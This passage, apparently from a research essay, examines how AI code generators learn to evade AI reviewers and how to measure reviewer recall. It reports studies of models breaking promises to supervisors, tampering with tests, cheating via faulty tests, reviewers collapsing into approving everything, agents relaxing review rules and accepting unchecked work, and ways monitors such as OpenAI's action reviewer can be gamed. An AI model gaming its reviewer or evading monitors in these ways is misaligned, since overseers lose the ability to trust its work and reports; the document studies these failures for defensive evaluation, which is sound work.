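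The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a larger effect in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when the grader described rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The belief about the grader therefore changed the rate of broken promises by 78 points for the late checkpoint and 16 points for the early one.

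The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it had read any of the documents, so most of the 78 points came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model behave better. This is consistent with a model that already acted as if finishing the task was what counted.

Learning to cheat on tests seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests. On short Python problems, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned test tampering, so what these models learned apparently extends beyond it.

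The evidence for growth during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, and the coding tasks were mostly short. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend, although this would produce the trend only if it affected late checkpoints more than early ones. The experiments measured choices of style and honesty, not how many faults a reward-seeking generator would get past a reviewer.

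The o3 checkpoints had never received a reward from the fictional grader in the documents, but reading about its preferences was enough to change the code they wrote. This exposes a weakness in the idea of a held-out reviewer. Even if a developer keeps a reviewer's verdicts out of training, the generator can still learn the reviewer's criteria, for instance from published documentation or from review comments in the code it trains on.

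## What happens when both sides adapt

In those experiments, the monitor stayed fixed while the generator learned. A developer can also keep training the reviewer on the generator's newest code, so that it learns to catch faults it has started to miss. This might prevent the loss of recall seen in the fixed monitors. But training the reviewer also requires a reward, which the reviewer can hack just as a generator can.

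### What the reviewer earns its reward for

The table compares three ways to reward the two models. In each cell, the first number is the generator's reward and the second is the reviewer's.

| Outcome | Both earn reward for acceptance | Each earns reward for defeating the other | Reviewer earns reward for matching a hidden check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound change, passed | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Sound change, rejected | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
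| Faulty change, passed | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Faulty change, rejected | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Under the first scheme, both models do best when the reviewer passes everything, even if neither has any information about the other. Few developers would choose this scheme on purpose, but they could end up with something like it by accident. People notice false alarms at once but may never notice missed faults, so a reviewer that learns from their reactions will probably learn to report less.

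Setting the models against each other doesn't solve the problem. Under the second scheme, the reviewer does best by rejecting everything, and if it has to give reasons, it will learn to invent faults.

A reviewer can keep inventing faults even when the developer checks its verdicts. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to grade mathematical proofs and rewarded it for grades close to those of experts. They realised that it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right grade and citing problems that didn't exist. So they trained a second model to judge whether the cited problems were real, and made its rating part of the verifier's reward. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. Because the second model supplied both the reward and the measurement, some of that rise may come from the verifier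 learning to write analyses that the second model rates highly, rather than from more accurate analyses. For code, a simpler remedy is to require the reviewer to supply an input that makes the program fail, though this works only for faults that show up when the program runs.

The third scheme rewards only correct verdicts, but it can still teach the reviewer to pass every change. In the invented table of 100 changes, the reviewer gave 88 correct verdicts, and passing everything would have given 80. Suppose the generator improves until 95 changes in 100 are sound. With the same recall (80%) and false alarm rate (10%), the reviewer now gives 89.5 correct verdicts on average, while passing everything gives 95, so training would favour passing everything. Training on equal numbers of sound and faulty changes avoids this, since the original reviewer would be right 85% of the time and one that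 passes everything would be right 50% of the time.

A penalty for missed faults is a more fragile fix, as Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, show. Take a reviewer that has no evidence about a change, and let *p* be the share of changes that are sound. It earns 1 for a right verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one, plus a further λ if it passes a faulty change. Passing blindly then pays better than rejecting blindly whenever

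λ < (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*).

The penalty has to exceed about 11 if 87% of changes are sound and 36 if 95% are, so the developer would have to keep raising it as the generator improved. Luo and colleagues instead tie the reward to evidence. A verdict backed by the required evidence earns 1 if right and loses 1 if wrong. Without that evidence, rejecting earns nothing and accepting loses 1, so *p* no longer matters. For a code reviewer, the evidence might be a record of the tests it ran.

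None of these repairs changes the generator's reward. Under the third scheme, the generator still gets a reward of 1 for a faulty change that the reviewer approves, so training rewards evasion until the reviewer learns to catch it. Once the developer uses a hidden check to assign rewards, they need another hidden check, kept out of training, to measure the result.

### When one model learns both jobs

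If the two roles have separate weights, an update to the generator leaves the reviewer as it was. If they share weights, the update changes both. Let *u* be a small update that improves the model's reward for writing code, and let *g* be the gradient of its review quality, which describes how that quality responds to each weight. Then

change in review quality ≈ *g* · *u*.

The product is positive when writing and reviewing code call for similar changes to the model, such as a better understanding of permissions. It is negative when learning to write code for the reward makes the model a worse reviewer, for example by leading it to treat a missing ownership check as normal. The mathematics doesn't determine the sign, which may differ between kinds of fault.

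When a model's own verdict is its reward, it can score higher either by writing better answers or by judging more leniently. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, tested this with a small Cohere model on prompts containing checkable instructions, such as a length limit. The model used the same weights to write answers and to judge them against a checklist. Within 400 training steps, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% on a separate benchmark that uses fixed rules to check whether instructions were followed. The model, as judge, had come to approve almost everything, which the researchers call "always-yes collapse".

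They offer two explanations. One is that updates for the two roles are coupled, as described above. The other is that a model tends to be overconfident about the answers it finds easiest to write, a blind spot the generator and verifier share. Another of their runs, which used a fixed copy of the starting model as the verifier, helps to separate these explanations. It scored 73.8% after 200 steps, so training neither helped nor hurt. Because this verifier was identical to the generator at first, the result suggests that the collapse came from letting the verifier change along with the generator, although the collapsed run was also twice as long.

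Dash and colleagues prevented the collapse by also training the model to judge examples with known labels and fresh examples of its own work, and by penalising approvals of answers that had failed the checklist. The score then rose to 77.0% after 100 steps. Using a fixed OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters as the verifier raised the score further, to 82.4% after 200 steps, but that model was unrelated to the one being trained and stronger than it.

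According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training on one prompt can affect a hack on another only through the model's shared parameters, and this sharing suppresses hacks that occur across few prompts and amplifies those that occur across many. An omission that a reviewer overlooks in every kind of program would therefore be more likely to spread than one it overlooks in a single unusual case. Writing and reviewing may affect each other in the same way, but this is still conjecture.

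### Training both roles against known answers

Joint training has gone much better when the rewards came from outside the two models. In an early example, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large "prover" to solve school mathematics problems and a smaller verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. In one role the prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the other for incorrect solutions that did. Each round, the verifier restarted from its original weights and trained on a mixture that included solutions from earlier rounds, with known answers as labels.

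As the rounds went on, provers generally needed more training to fool the verifier. One verifier, pre-trained with a hundredth of the prover's computation, withstood all three kinds of attack after the first round, at least for the 8,000 steps that each attack lasted. The verifier improved even in a variant where the prover was rewarded only for getting its answers accepted. Each round of that variant ended once fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right, which generally took longer in later rounds.

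In the main experiment, a verifier of the same size as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover very similar to its verifier can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes. If so, that would be a reason not to use closely related models as reviewers, but they could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the result. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, so the experiment compared model sizes, not families.

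Single models have since learned both to write code and to check it. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for writing programs that passed trusted tests, and for writing its own tests that accepted correct programs and failed faulty ones. On average, test accuracy rose by 37.8 percentage points and program accuracy by 5.3. In another run, they rewarded tests only for accepting every correct program, and the tests became more permissive. Faulty programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward.

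In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and compare pairs of them, and used trusted tests to reward both jobs. Neither role gained anything from the other's approval, but two kinds of reward hacking could still occur. The verifier could give every program a middling score, so that it was never very wrong. The model could also write empty programs, which are easy to recognise as faulty. The researchers prevented the first by rewarding only confident, correct scores, and the second by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

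With these limits, joint training improved the programs. On three benchmarks, the model's first attempts were correct 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more often than those of a model trained only to write programs, with the same number of training samples. This is the best evidence that learning to review programs can make a model better at writing them. A verifier trained on the generator's current output was also better at choosing the best of 16 programs than one trained on programs collected before training began.

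Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that a single model that both writes and tests a program will write easy tests if it can read the program, so that the program passes. They call this "self-collusion". They instead trained a separate coder and tester with opposed rewards, starting both from the same checkpoint, and checked the tests against a reference solution. With the smallest models, the coder averaged 57.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 55.9% for a single model that did both jobs but wrote tests without seeing the program. When the separate tester couldn't see the program either, the coder averaged only 55.0%, so the advantage seems to come from the tester reading the code rather than from separate weights. The comparison can't show whether the single model would have colluded, because it never read the programs it tested.

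*Code-A1* also tested something close to the second scheme in the payoff table. When the tester earned reward only for breaking programs, a combined score for the accuracy and strength of its tests fell from 7.1 to 3.9, even though the researchers corrected its wrong answers. When it earned reward only for valid tests, it wrote trivial ones. An equal mixture of the two rewards worked best.

The DeepSeek researchers started each new proof generator from the verifier's weights, and later verifiers from a model that combined proof writing and verification. One final model did both jobs, and experts found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Before the researchers trained the generator to assess itself, though, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

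These projects show that one model can learn both jobs when the rewards are tied to known answers or trusted tests, but none compared a partner from the same model family with an equally skilled one from a different family.

### Adapting within a conversation

Both sides can also adapt while their weights stay fixed, because each response depends on the conversation so far. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, used one model as both the author and the judge of college application essays. For five rounds, the judge scored the essay and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the last versions had become worse. The scores from a copy of the judge that saw only one essay at a time stayed close to the human scores.

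The inflation was clear when author and judge were given the same number of earlier versions. When one was given more than the other, the gap between the judge and the human readers was no longer statistically significant. Sharing the same history seems to have mattered more than how long it was. The effect was weaker in GPT-4. Both models are old, and judging an essay is more subjective than checking whether a program works, but the result is another reason to start each review in a fresh session.

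Accurate feedback can also make reviewers lenient. In the main experiment by Luo and colleagues, two agents running the same Qwen model each completed ten tasks and reviewed each other's work after every task. The rule allowed them to accept work only after reading its complete log, but the logs were too long to send, so they had to reject everything. About 87% of the work was correct, so agents that followed the rule kept learning that their rejections were wrong. They wrote notes to themselves that relaxed the rule, then began accepting work without the log. Both agents did so in 65.0% of episodes, though never in the first.

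The researchers call this collusion, but it required no secret agreement. Most of the work the agents accepted was sound, but the reviewers had stopped checking and would have accepted faulty work just as readily. Training with the evidence-based reward cut the rate to 1.0% without detectably changing how well the agents did their own tasks. The trained agents also kept refusing when their partner was untrained. An earlier study by Shi and colleagues, which introduced the task, found that limiting the agents' memory of past episodes also reduced the problem.

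### What ends a long series of reviews

Coding agents can now go through many more rounds than the essay writers did; the Claude Code pull request had more than fifty. InfoQ also reports that a reviewer on the Claude Code team spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. A change can therefore go through many rounds of comments without anyone examining the new code many times.

Whether extra rounds make review safer depends heavily on the rule for stopping. In the earlier example, the reviewer misses a fault one time in five, independently in each round. If review stops at the first approval, the fault gets through within five rounds about 67% of the time. But if any report blocks the change until someone shows that the fault is gone, five rounds catch it more than 99.9% of the time. Extra rounds also produce more false alarms. With a 10% false alarm rate per round, 41% of sound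 changes would receive at least one false report in five rounds.

The Claude Code team lets open findings block a merge, which is closer to the second rule. That protection depends on who can close a finding. If the generator can persuade the reviewer to withdraw a correct one, the generator is again searching for whatever the reviewer will approve. Neither rule helps with a flaw that the reviewer misses in every round.

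OpenAI limits this kind of search in a related system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate Codex agent that reviews actions instead of code. Codex normally works inside a sandbox that restricts the files and network connections it can use. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, the reviewer approves or denies it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

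The reviewer gives a reason with each denial, and that reason reveals what it objects to, just as a review comment does. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer and automatically stops a run after repeated denials. On artificial test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that were harmful through overeagerness, such as weakening security settings. It denied 99.3% of harmful actions caused by prompt injection in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when the test included more categories, such as destructive deletions. The cases it missed in the broader test were mostly less serious. On a hard monitoring benchmark, it caught 96.1% of runs, where a run counted as caught if the reviewer denied any action in it.

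The 9.7% figure shows why the stopping rule matters. If each attempt at an overeager action independently had that chance of approval, an agent making ten attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Stopping after three denials would reduce that to 26%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an agent that has read the reasons for earlier denials might succeed more often.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system offers no guarantees. Their own testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The system also can't protect against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look harmless or act within the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

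### When a rejected cheat still spreads

A generator can also learn from what happened to other agents' code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. Vaid told the agents to report such a problem and forbade them to get around the test. Agents running one of OpenAI's models cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. When they could read a shared record that labeled a teammate's cheat "accepted", 94% of those that saw it cheated.

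In most of the experiments, a program labelled the code according to whether it passed the visible tests. In one, Vaid instead used an AI reviewer that read the code and ran on the same model as the workers. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so there was no sign of a shared blind spot or of leniency toward its own model's work. But 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat, nearly always labelled "rejected", also cheated.

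A likely reason is that the record served both as permission and as a demonstration. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered. But the cheat also showed the agents working code that passed the faulty test, and no honest program passed it. A teammate's warning in the team's chat worked well when the record had not labelled the cheat, with 20% of agents still cheating, but 82% cheated when the record already marked it as accepted.

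Cheating carried over to a new problem mainly within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation, 70% cheated again with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had the same kind of faulty test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in real projects. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop agents from copying them.

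## How to test whether a reviewer still works

It was clear which programs in Vaid's test were cheats, so Vaid could report that the reviewer passed only 1 of 172. A working repository has no list of faulty changes, so a company that wants to measure its reviewer's recall must identify them itself. A thorough evaluator would define what counts as a fault, build a hidden correctness check, plant known faults, test the reviewer on fresh code as the generator's training proceeds, and compare several reviewers on the same changes.

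### Deciding what counts as a fault

An evaluator can count a change as faulty if the program does the wrong thing on some input that its requirements allow. For the invoice download, one such input is a request from a second customer. Before seeing any reviewer's verdict, the evaluator should settle doubtful cases, such as whether to count unwritten requirements like keeping each customer's invoices private.

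The same verdicts can look much better or worse depending on these decisions. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen had five models judge correct and buggy versions of short programs from three benchmarks. The models rejected much of the correct code, especially when also asked to explain and fix any problem. On one benchmark, that request raised GPT-4o's false rejections from 26% to 73% and lowered its false acceptances from 2% to zero. In nearly half of the false rejections that came with reasons, the models claimed the algorithm was wrong, and in another 14% they invented a requirement.

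*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models and checked the answer key. One benchmark's released tests defined their checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded had passed. Farrag first removed the programs whose labels conflicted with stronger tests. On the remaining 424 programs labeled correct, the reviewers' false-rejection rate was 10.6% when they gave only a verdict. Farrag then searched for inputs that would break these programs and found that 79 of the programs were defective. With the corrected labels, the false-rejection rate was 3.7%, or 5.0% if programs that fail only at extreme numerical values still count as correct.

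Labels explain only part of the difference from the original study. Under the original scoring, the newer models rejected an average of 20.3% of correct programs when asked to explain and fix, compared with 60.7% for the older ones. The corrected rates may also make the reviewers look better than they are, because Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected. A defect in a program that every reviewer accepted would count as a missed fault, but the search was much less likely to find it. A company that investigates only the changes its reviewer flags will have the same bias.

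### A check that stays out of training

The hidden correctness check then applies the definition to each change. It can combine tests, formal proofs and careful expert inspection, as long as neither model sees it and the developer never trains on its results. For the invoice code, it should include requests from customers who don't own the invoice.

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with two other ways of catching agents that cheat on programming problems. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked on 154 hard problems in folders containing tests they could read and edit. The researchers hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They also had language models judge the finished programs and recorded any changes to the test files. They examined 27 suspicious cases by hand.

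Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test. Seven were clear cheats, three used shortcuts that don't solve the problem in general, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three other programs used a shortcut that also passed the held-out tests. Held-out tests therefore raise false alarms about cheating, but they work better for testing code reviewers, because an honest attempt that misses an edge case is still faulty.

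Changes to the test files were an even weaker sign of whether the code was correct. Google's agent modified a test file once and deleted test files five times, but its program was correct in all six cases.

The best judges did well, though on few examples. GPT-5 missed 2 of the 12 confirmed cheats in the programs by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, and both misses were on problems with a wrong test. With 12 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 5% to 45%. Gabor and colleagues also read few of the programs that no method had flagged, so a cheat that got past every method would probably not be among the 12. A good judge of cheating is not necessarily a good code reviewer. GPT-5 rightly called the four honest failures legitimate attempts, but a code reviewer that passed them would have missed four faults.

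A hidden check also gives misleading results if it misses the same faults as the reviewer. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 faults and the check finds 80 of them. The reviewer catches 72 of those 80, but only 5 of the other 20. The evaluator will calculate a recall of 72/80, or 90%, when the true recall is 77%, and will count the other 5 catches as false alarms. The evaluator should investigate the reviewer's objections to code that passes the hidden check. In one search through programs that reviewers had rejected, Farrag confirmed 39 new defects, 29 of which a reviewer had already named.

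### Planting known faults

An evaluator can test a reviewer with planted faults, which are known in advance and don't have to be found first. The evaluator takes sound changes, inserts one fault into each, and mixes them with ordinary changes so that not every change in the batch is faulty. The evaluator also submits the sound versions to measure false alarms.

If the reviewer's miss rate is *m*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent planted faults is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For *m* = 1% and *n* = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if a reviewer catches all 300, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate on faults of that kind is no more than about 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*. The 300 faults have to be different. Ten variations on each of 30 faults give much weaker evidence, because a reviewer that recognises one variation will probably recognise the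 others.

In Farrag's study, a Codex agent running GPT-6.2 Astra caught all 157 planted bugs in one of the benchmarks, which puts the upper limit on its miss rate at about 2%. But it rejected 26 of the 143 correct programs, or 18%. The agent ran code in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it had first replaced the program with its own fix, so it never tested the program it was reviewing. Farrag also cites a study of chip designs in which twelve models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, although all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. A test that used only faulty designs would not have shown most of the difference between those models.

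A reviewer that catches most planted bugs may still miss many that a model makes by itself. If an evaluator deletes the ownership check from a sound version of the invoice code, the documentation may still mention the check, and the code may still contain an unused function for looking up the invoice's owner. A generator that forgets about ownership altogether leaves no such traces. The six reviewers in Farrag's main experiment missed about 1% of the planted bugs, while the judges in Zhou's test accepted 26% to 60% of the programs that a model had got wrong by itself. Zhou's judges were weaker and the problems were harder, so planting can't be the only reason for the gap, but it may contribute.

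Whoever plants the faults can include only the kinds they think of. If a model from the reviewer's family plants them, the set will lack the faults that both models overlook. Better sources are natural faults that the hidden check found in the generator's earlier code, or faults that caused past incidents. The evaluator can also compare the reviewer's recall on planted and natural faults of the same kind. If recall is 95% on planted faults and 70% on natural ones, the planted set can still show whether the reviewer has changed, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how many faults the reviewer misses.

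### Testing the generator's newest code

A fixed set of faults, planted or natural, cannot show what the generator has learned since the evaluator collected it. It also misses the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found only when models rated their own work. So the evaluator also needs on-policy tests, which use code the generator has just written. At several checkpoints during training, the generator attempts the same set of tasks, the reviewer judges the resulting changes, and the hidden check determines which are faulty.

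The share of changes the reviewer passes cannot replace the hidden check. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) repeatedly trained small code models on programs the models had written. In each round, a model wrote a pool of programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model on the selection. When the model filtered its own programs by scoring them, acceptance scores rose while correctness on standard benchmarks fell.

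Their explanation is that a filter can change what the generator learns only by treating some programs differently from others. If the generator writes program *c* with probability *p*(*c*) and the reviewer accepts it with probability *r*(*c*), then *c*'s share of the accepted programs is

*q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*)*r*(*c*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the overall acceptance rate. If the reviewer accepts every program with the same probability, *q* equals *p* and the filter does nothing, whether that probability is 20% or 99%. Fixed outside filters didn't prevent the decline either, though they checked only such things as whether the code compiled and met quality rules. The generator and reviewer were also the same model and changed together, so the rise in acceptance could have come from either role.

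An evaluator can test whether the reviewer has deteriorated or the code has become harder to review by having the original and current reviewers each read both old and new code. If the current reviewer misses more faults in the old code than the original did, the reviewer has deteriorated. If the original reviewer misses more faults in the new code than in the old, the code has become harder for it to review. This could be because the generator has learned to evade the reviewer or because the remaining faults are harder to find.

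Measuring a fall in recall takes more faults than one might expect. Suppose recall drops from 90% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a test at the usual 5% significance level, the number of faults the evaluator needs at each checkpoint is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196.

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% would take about 680 faults. The evaluator needs more changes than faults, because only some changes are faulty. If 20% are faulty, getting 200 faults takes about 1,000 changes per checkpoint. That rises to about 4,000 if the generator improves until only 5% are faulty.

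The required number of faults rises further if the evaluator compares many checkpoints or reuses tasks. Five independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Using a 1% level for each lowers that chance to about 5% but raises the required number of faults to about 290. Faults from the same task also provide less information than the same number from different tasks. By the formula Kohli used for judges, 200 faults are equivalent to only about 105 independent ones if each task has four faults and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.3. One of the benchmarks Farrag audited contained 533 pairs of programs but only 91 different requirements.

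A company that can't check every change can check a random sample, but the sample must include changes that the reviewer passed. Suppose the reviewer flags 240 of 1,000 changes, 160 of them correctly, and passes the other 760. An evaluator examines 200 of the passed changes and finds 10 faulty. This suggests that the reviewer missed about 38 faults in all, for a recall of 81%. But the 95% confidence interval for the share of passed changes that are faulty runs from roughly 3% to 9%, so recall could be from about 70% to 88%. This estimate is still more informative than the comment rate that OpenAI tracks, which needs no labels but doesn't measure how many faults the reviewer missed.

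### Comparing reviewers on the same code

If recall has fallen, the evaluator can give the same changes to a related reviewer, an unrelated reviewer and people to find out whether it has fallen for all of them. The changes should not show who wrote them, and the people should be able to run the code.

Giving every reviewer the same faults also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of the faults and another catches 80%. If their verdicts were independent, they would disagree on 26% of the faults, and the evaluator would need about 200 faults to detect the difference. If instead the better reviewer catches 12% of the faults that the other misses, and the other catches 2% that the better one misses, they disagree on only 14%, and about 110 faults are enough.

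Each model should review each change more than once, because its verdict can change from one attempt to the next. When Farrag happened to collect two answers to the same request, the verdict changed only 2.6% of the time. But 28 of the 167 initial rejections of supposedly correct programs became acceptances on the second attempt.

Human reviews can't be treated as ground truth, since McAleese and colleagues found that experienced programmers missed many of the bugs CriticGPT caught. They are still a useful check because nobody has trained the generator on human verdicts, and people's mistakes may have different causes from a model's.

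If two reviewers' findings are independent, their overlap can be used to estimate the total number of faults, much as biologists estimate animal populations by tagging. If each reviewer finds 70 faults and they have 49 in common, the estimate is 70 × 70 / 49 = 100. But related reviewers might share blind spots. If they each find 70 of the 100 faults and have 60 in common, the estimate is about 82, which is 18 too low.

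### An experiment on kinship

These comparisons can show that a related reviewer does worse on a generator's code, but it might just be a worse reviewer overall. The experiment outlined earlier would isolate the effect of sharing a model family by training copies of one generator against a related and an unrelated reviewer of equal skill. Researchers should first match the reviewers' skill on code written by people or by models from a third family. They should also train one copy of the generator on tests alone. Every copy should get the same tasks, tests and number of training steps, and both reviewers' weights should stay fixed.

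The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, and each is recall on the faults in that generator's code).

| Generator | Related reviewer | Unrelated reviewer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Trained on tests only | 65% | 75% | 70% |
| Trained on tests and the related reviewer's verdicts | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Trained on tests and the unrelated reviewer's verdicts | 55% | 55% | 68% |

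Before training, the related reviewer's recall on this generator's faults is 10 points lower than the other reviewer's, although the two do equally well on neutral code. This is the pattern expected from a shared blind spot. Training the generator on tests alone lowers recall by 5 points for both models and for people, which suggests that the code became harder to review, presumably because the tests removed the easiest faults.

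Evasion shows up as a further drop when a reviewer's verdicts are part of the reward. In this example, the related reviewer loses another 30 points when the generator trains on its verdicts, while human reviewers lose only 2. When the generator trains on the unrelated reviewer's verdicts instead, that reviewer loses 20 points. Being from the same model family therefore makes evasion 10 points worse, on top of the original blind spot. The evasion also carries over to the unrelated reviewer, which loses 15 points when the generator trains on the related reviewer's verdicts.

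The two losses start from different levels (65% and 75%), which makes the 10-point difference harder to interpret. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a second pair of reviewers that have equal recall on the generator's own code before training. They would still need the original pair, because matching reviewers this way hides any shared blind spot. A related reviewer that has such a blind spot could match the unrelated one on this code only if it were a better reviewer in general.

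The unrelated reviewer might also happen to suit this generator's code for reasons other than kinship. A mirrored version of the experiment, with a generator from the other family, would help to rule this out. Let *m*(X, Y) be the share of faults in generator Y's code that reviewer X misses. The average effect of kinship for families A and B is then

½ [*m*(A, A) − *m*(B, A) + *m*(B, B) − *m*(A, B)].

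Each reviewer and each generator appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a reviewer's general leniency and the general difficulty of finding a generator's faults both cancel out.

The experiment would be expensive because it needs many training runs. Two runs with the same settings can end very differently, and collecting more faults per run doesn't reduce that variation. If final recall has a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, detecting a 15-point difference between two set-ups takes 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 16 runs of each. The ten runs per set-up in the experiments with hackable tests would be enough to detect a difference of about 19 points.

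Researchers should report both recall and the number of faults that get through, since training can improve the released code even as it weakens the reviewer. In the table, the related reviewer's recall falls from 70% to 35%. If training also reduced the share of faulty changes from 20% to 8%, the number of faults released per 100 changes would still fall, from 6 to 5.2.

### Rewarding a model for finding weaknesses

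A generator may miss a reviewer's weakness in one training run but find it in another. Researchers can look for weaknesses more actively by rewarding a model for exposing them. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes such a test in a simplified word game. A small Llama 2 model gives a clue, and a fixed program guesses words. The true score is the number of good words guessed before a bad one. During training, the model receives a reward from a deliberately flawed overseer instead of this score.

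Ordinary training revealed only part of the weakness in an overseer that ignored two of the four bad words. After that training, the model's true score was 2.78, but the overseer gave it 4.22. The researchers then added an incentive to raise the overseer's score while lowering the score a flawless overseer would give. The true score fell 38%, to 1.73, while the flawed overseer's score fell only 5%, to 4.00.

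The same test can compare ways of reviewing. When the researchers added a critic, a second model that pointed out bad words the overseer might have missed, the true score was 2.95 without the incentive and 2.87 with it. The critic didn't fix an overseer that misjudged how close words were in meaning, and in that case the true score fell from 2.60 to 2.40.

A developer could run a similar test on a code reviewer with an isolated copy of the generator, using the hidden check in place of the flawless overseer. The developer would delete the copy afterwards. The game is much simpler than programming, and its overseers were short programs with known flaws, so the sizes of these effects won't carry over. If the developer finds no weakness, that shows only that this model didn't find one with this amount of training. In the game, a simple search over many random clues exploited the overseers more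 than the trained model did.

### Letting outsiders judge the evidence

A company that tests its own reviewer chooses the faults, the checkpoints and which results to publish. Outside evaluators can correct for this only if they have enough access, as a recent review of Anthropic's broader safety evidence illustrates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. The report describes how the company monitors its internal use of its models and how it evaluates that monitoring, and it lists pull-request reviews among the measures that can block an action. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, so this reviewer comes from the same family as the models being assessed.

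A low number of reported faults is reassuring only if the reviewer would have reported more had there been more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised a similar concern when it reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

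Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review, which they call relatively lightweight, solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

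Because a report isn't enough to judge a code reviewer, outsiders would have to draw their own random sample of changes the reviewer passed, run their own hidden check on that sample, and plant faults without telling the company which changes contain them.

### What no behavioural test can exclude

Every confidence limit applies only to changes like the ones in the test. Suppose a generator writes a fault that its reviewer overlooks, but only in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 changes. A test of 300 randomly chosen changes has about a 3% chance of including such a case. A company that merges 30,000 changes a day would release about three of these faults in that time. Testing more changes lowers the frequency at which such a fault can go unnoticed, but not to zero.

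A generator might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Hiding the test among ordinary work makes it harder to recognise. But a generator that writes sound code in every test and faulty code elsewhere will get the same test results as one that always writes sound code.

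Verdicts alone also cannot show why a reviewer passed a fault. The kinship experiment can show that training on the reviewer's verdicts caused recall to fall, but not whether either model intended it.

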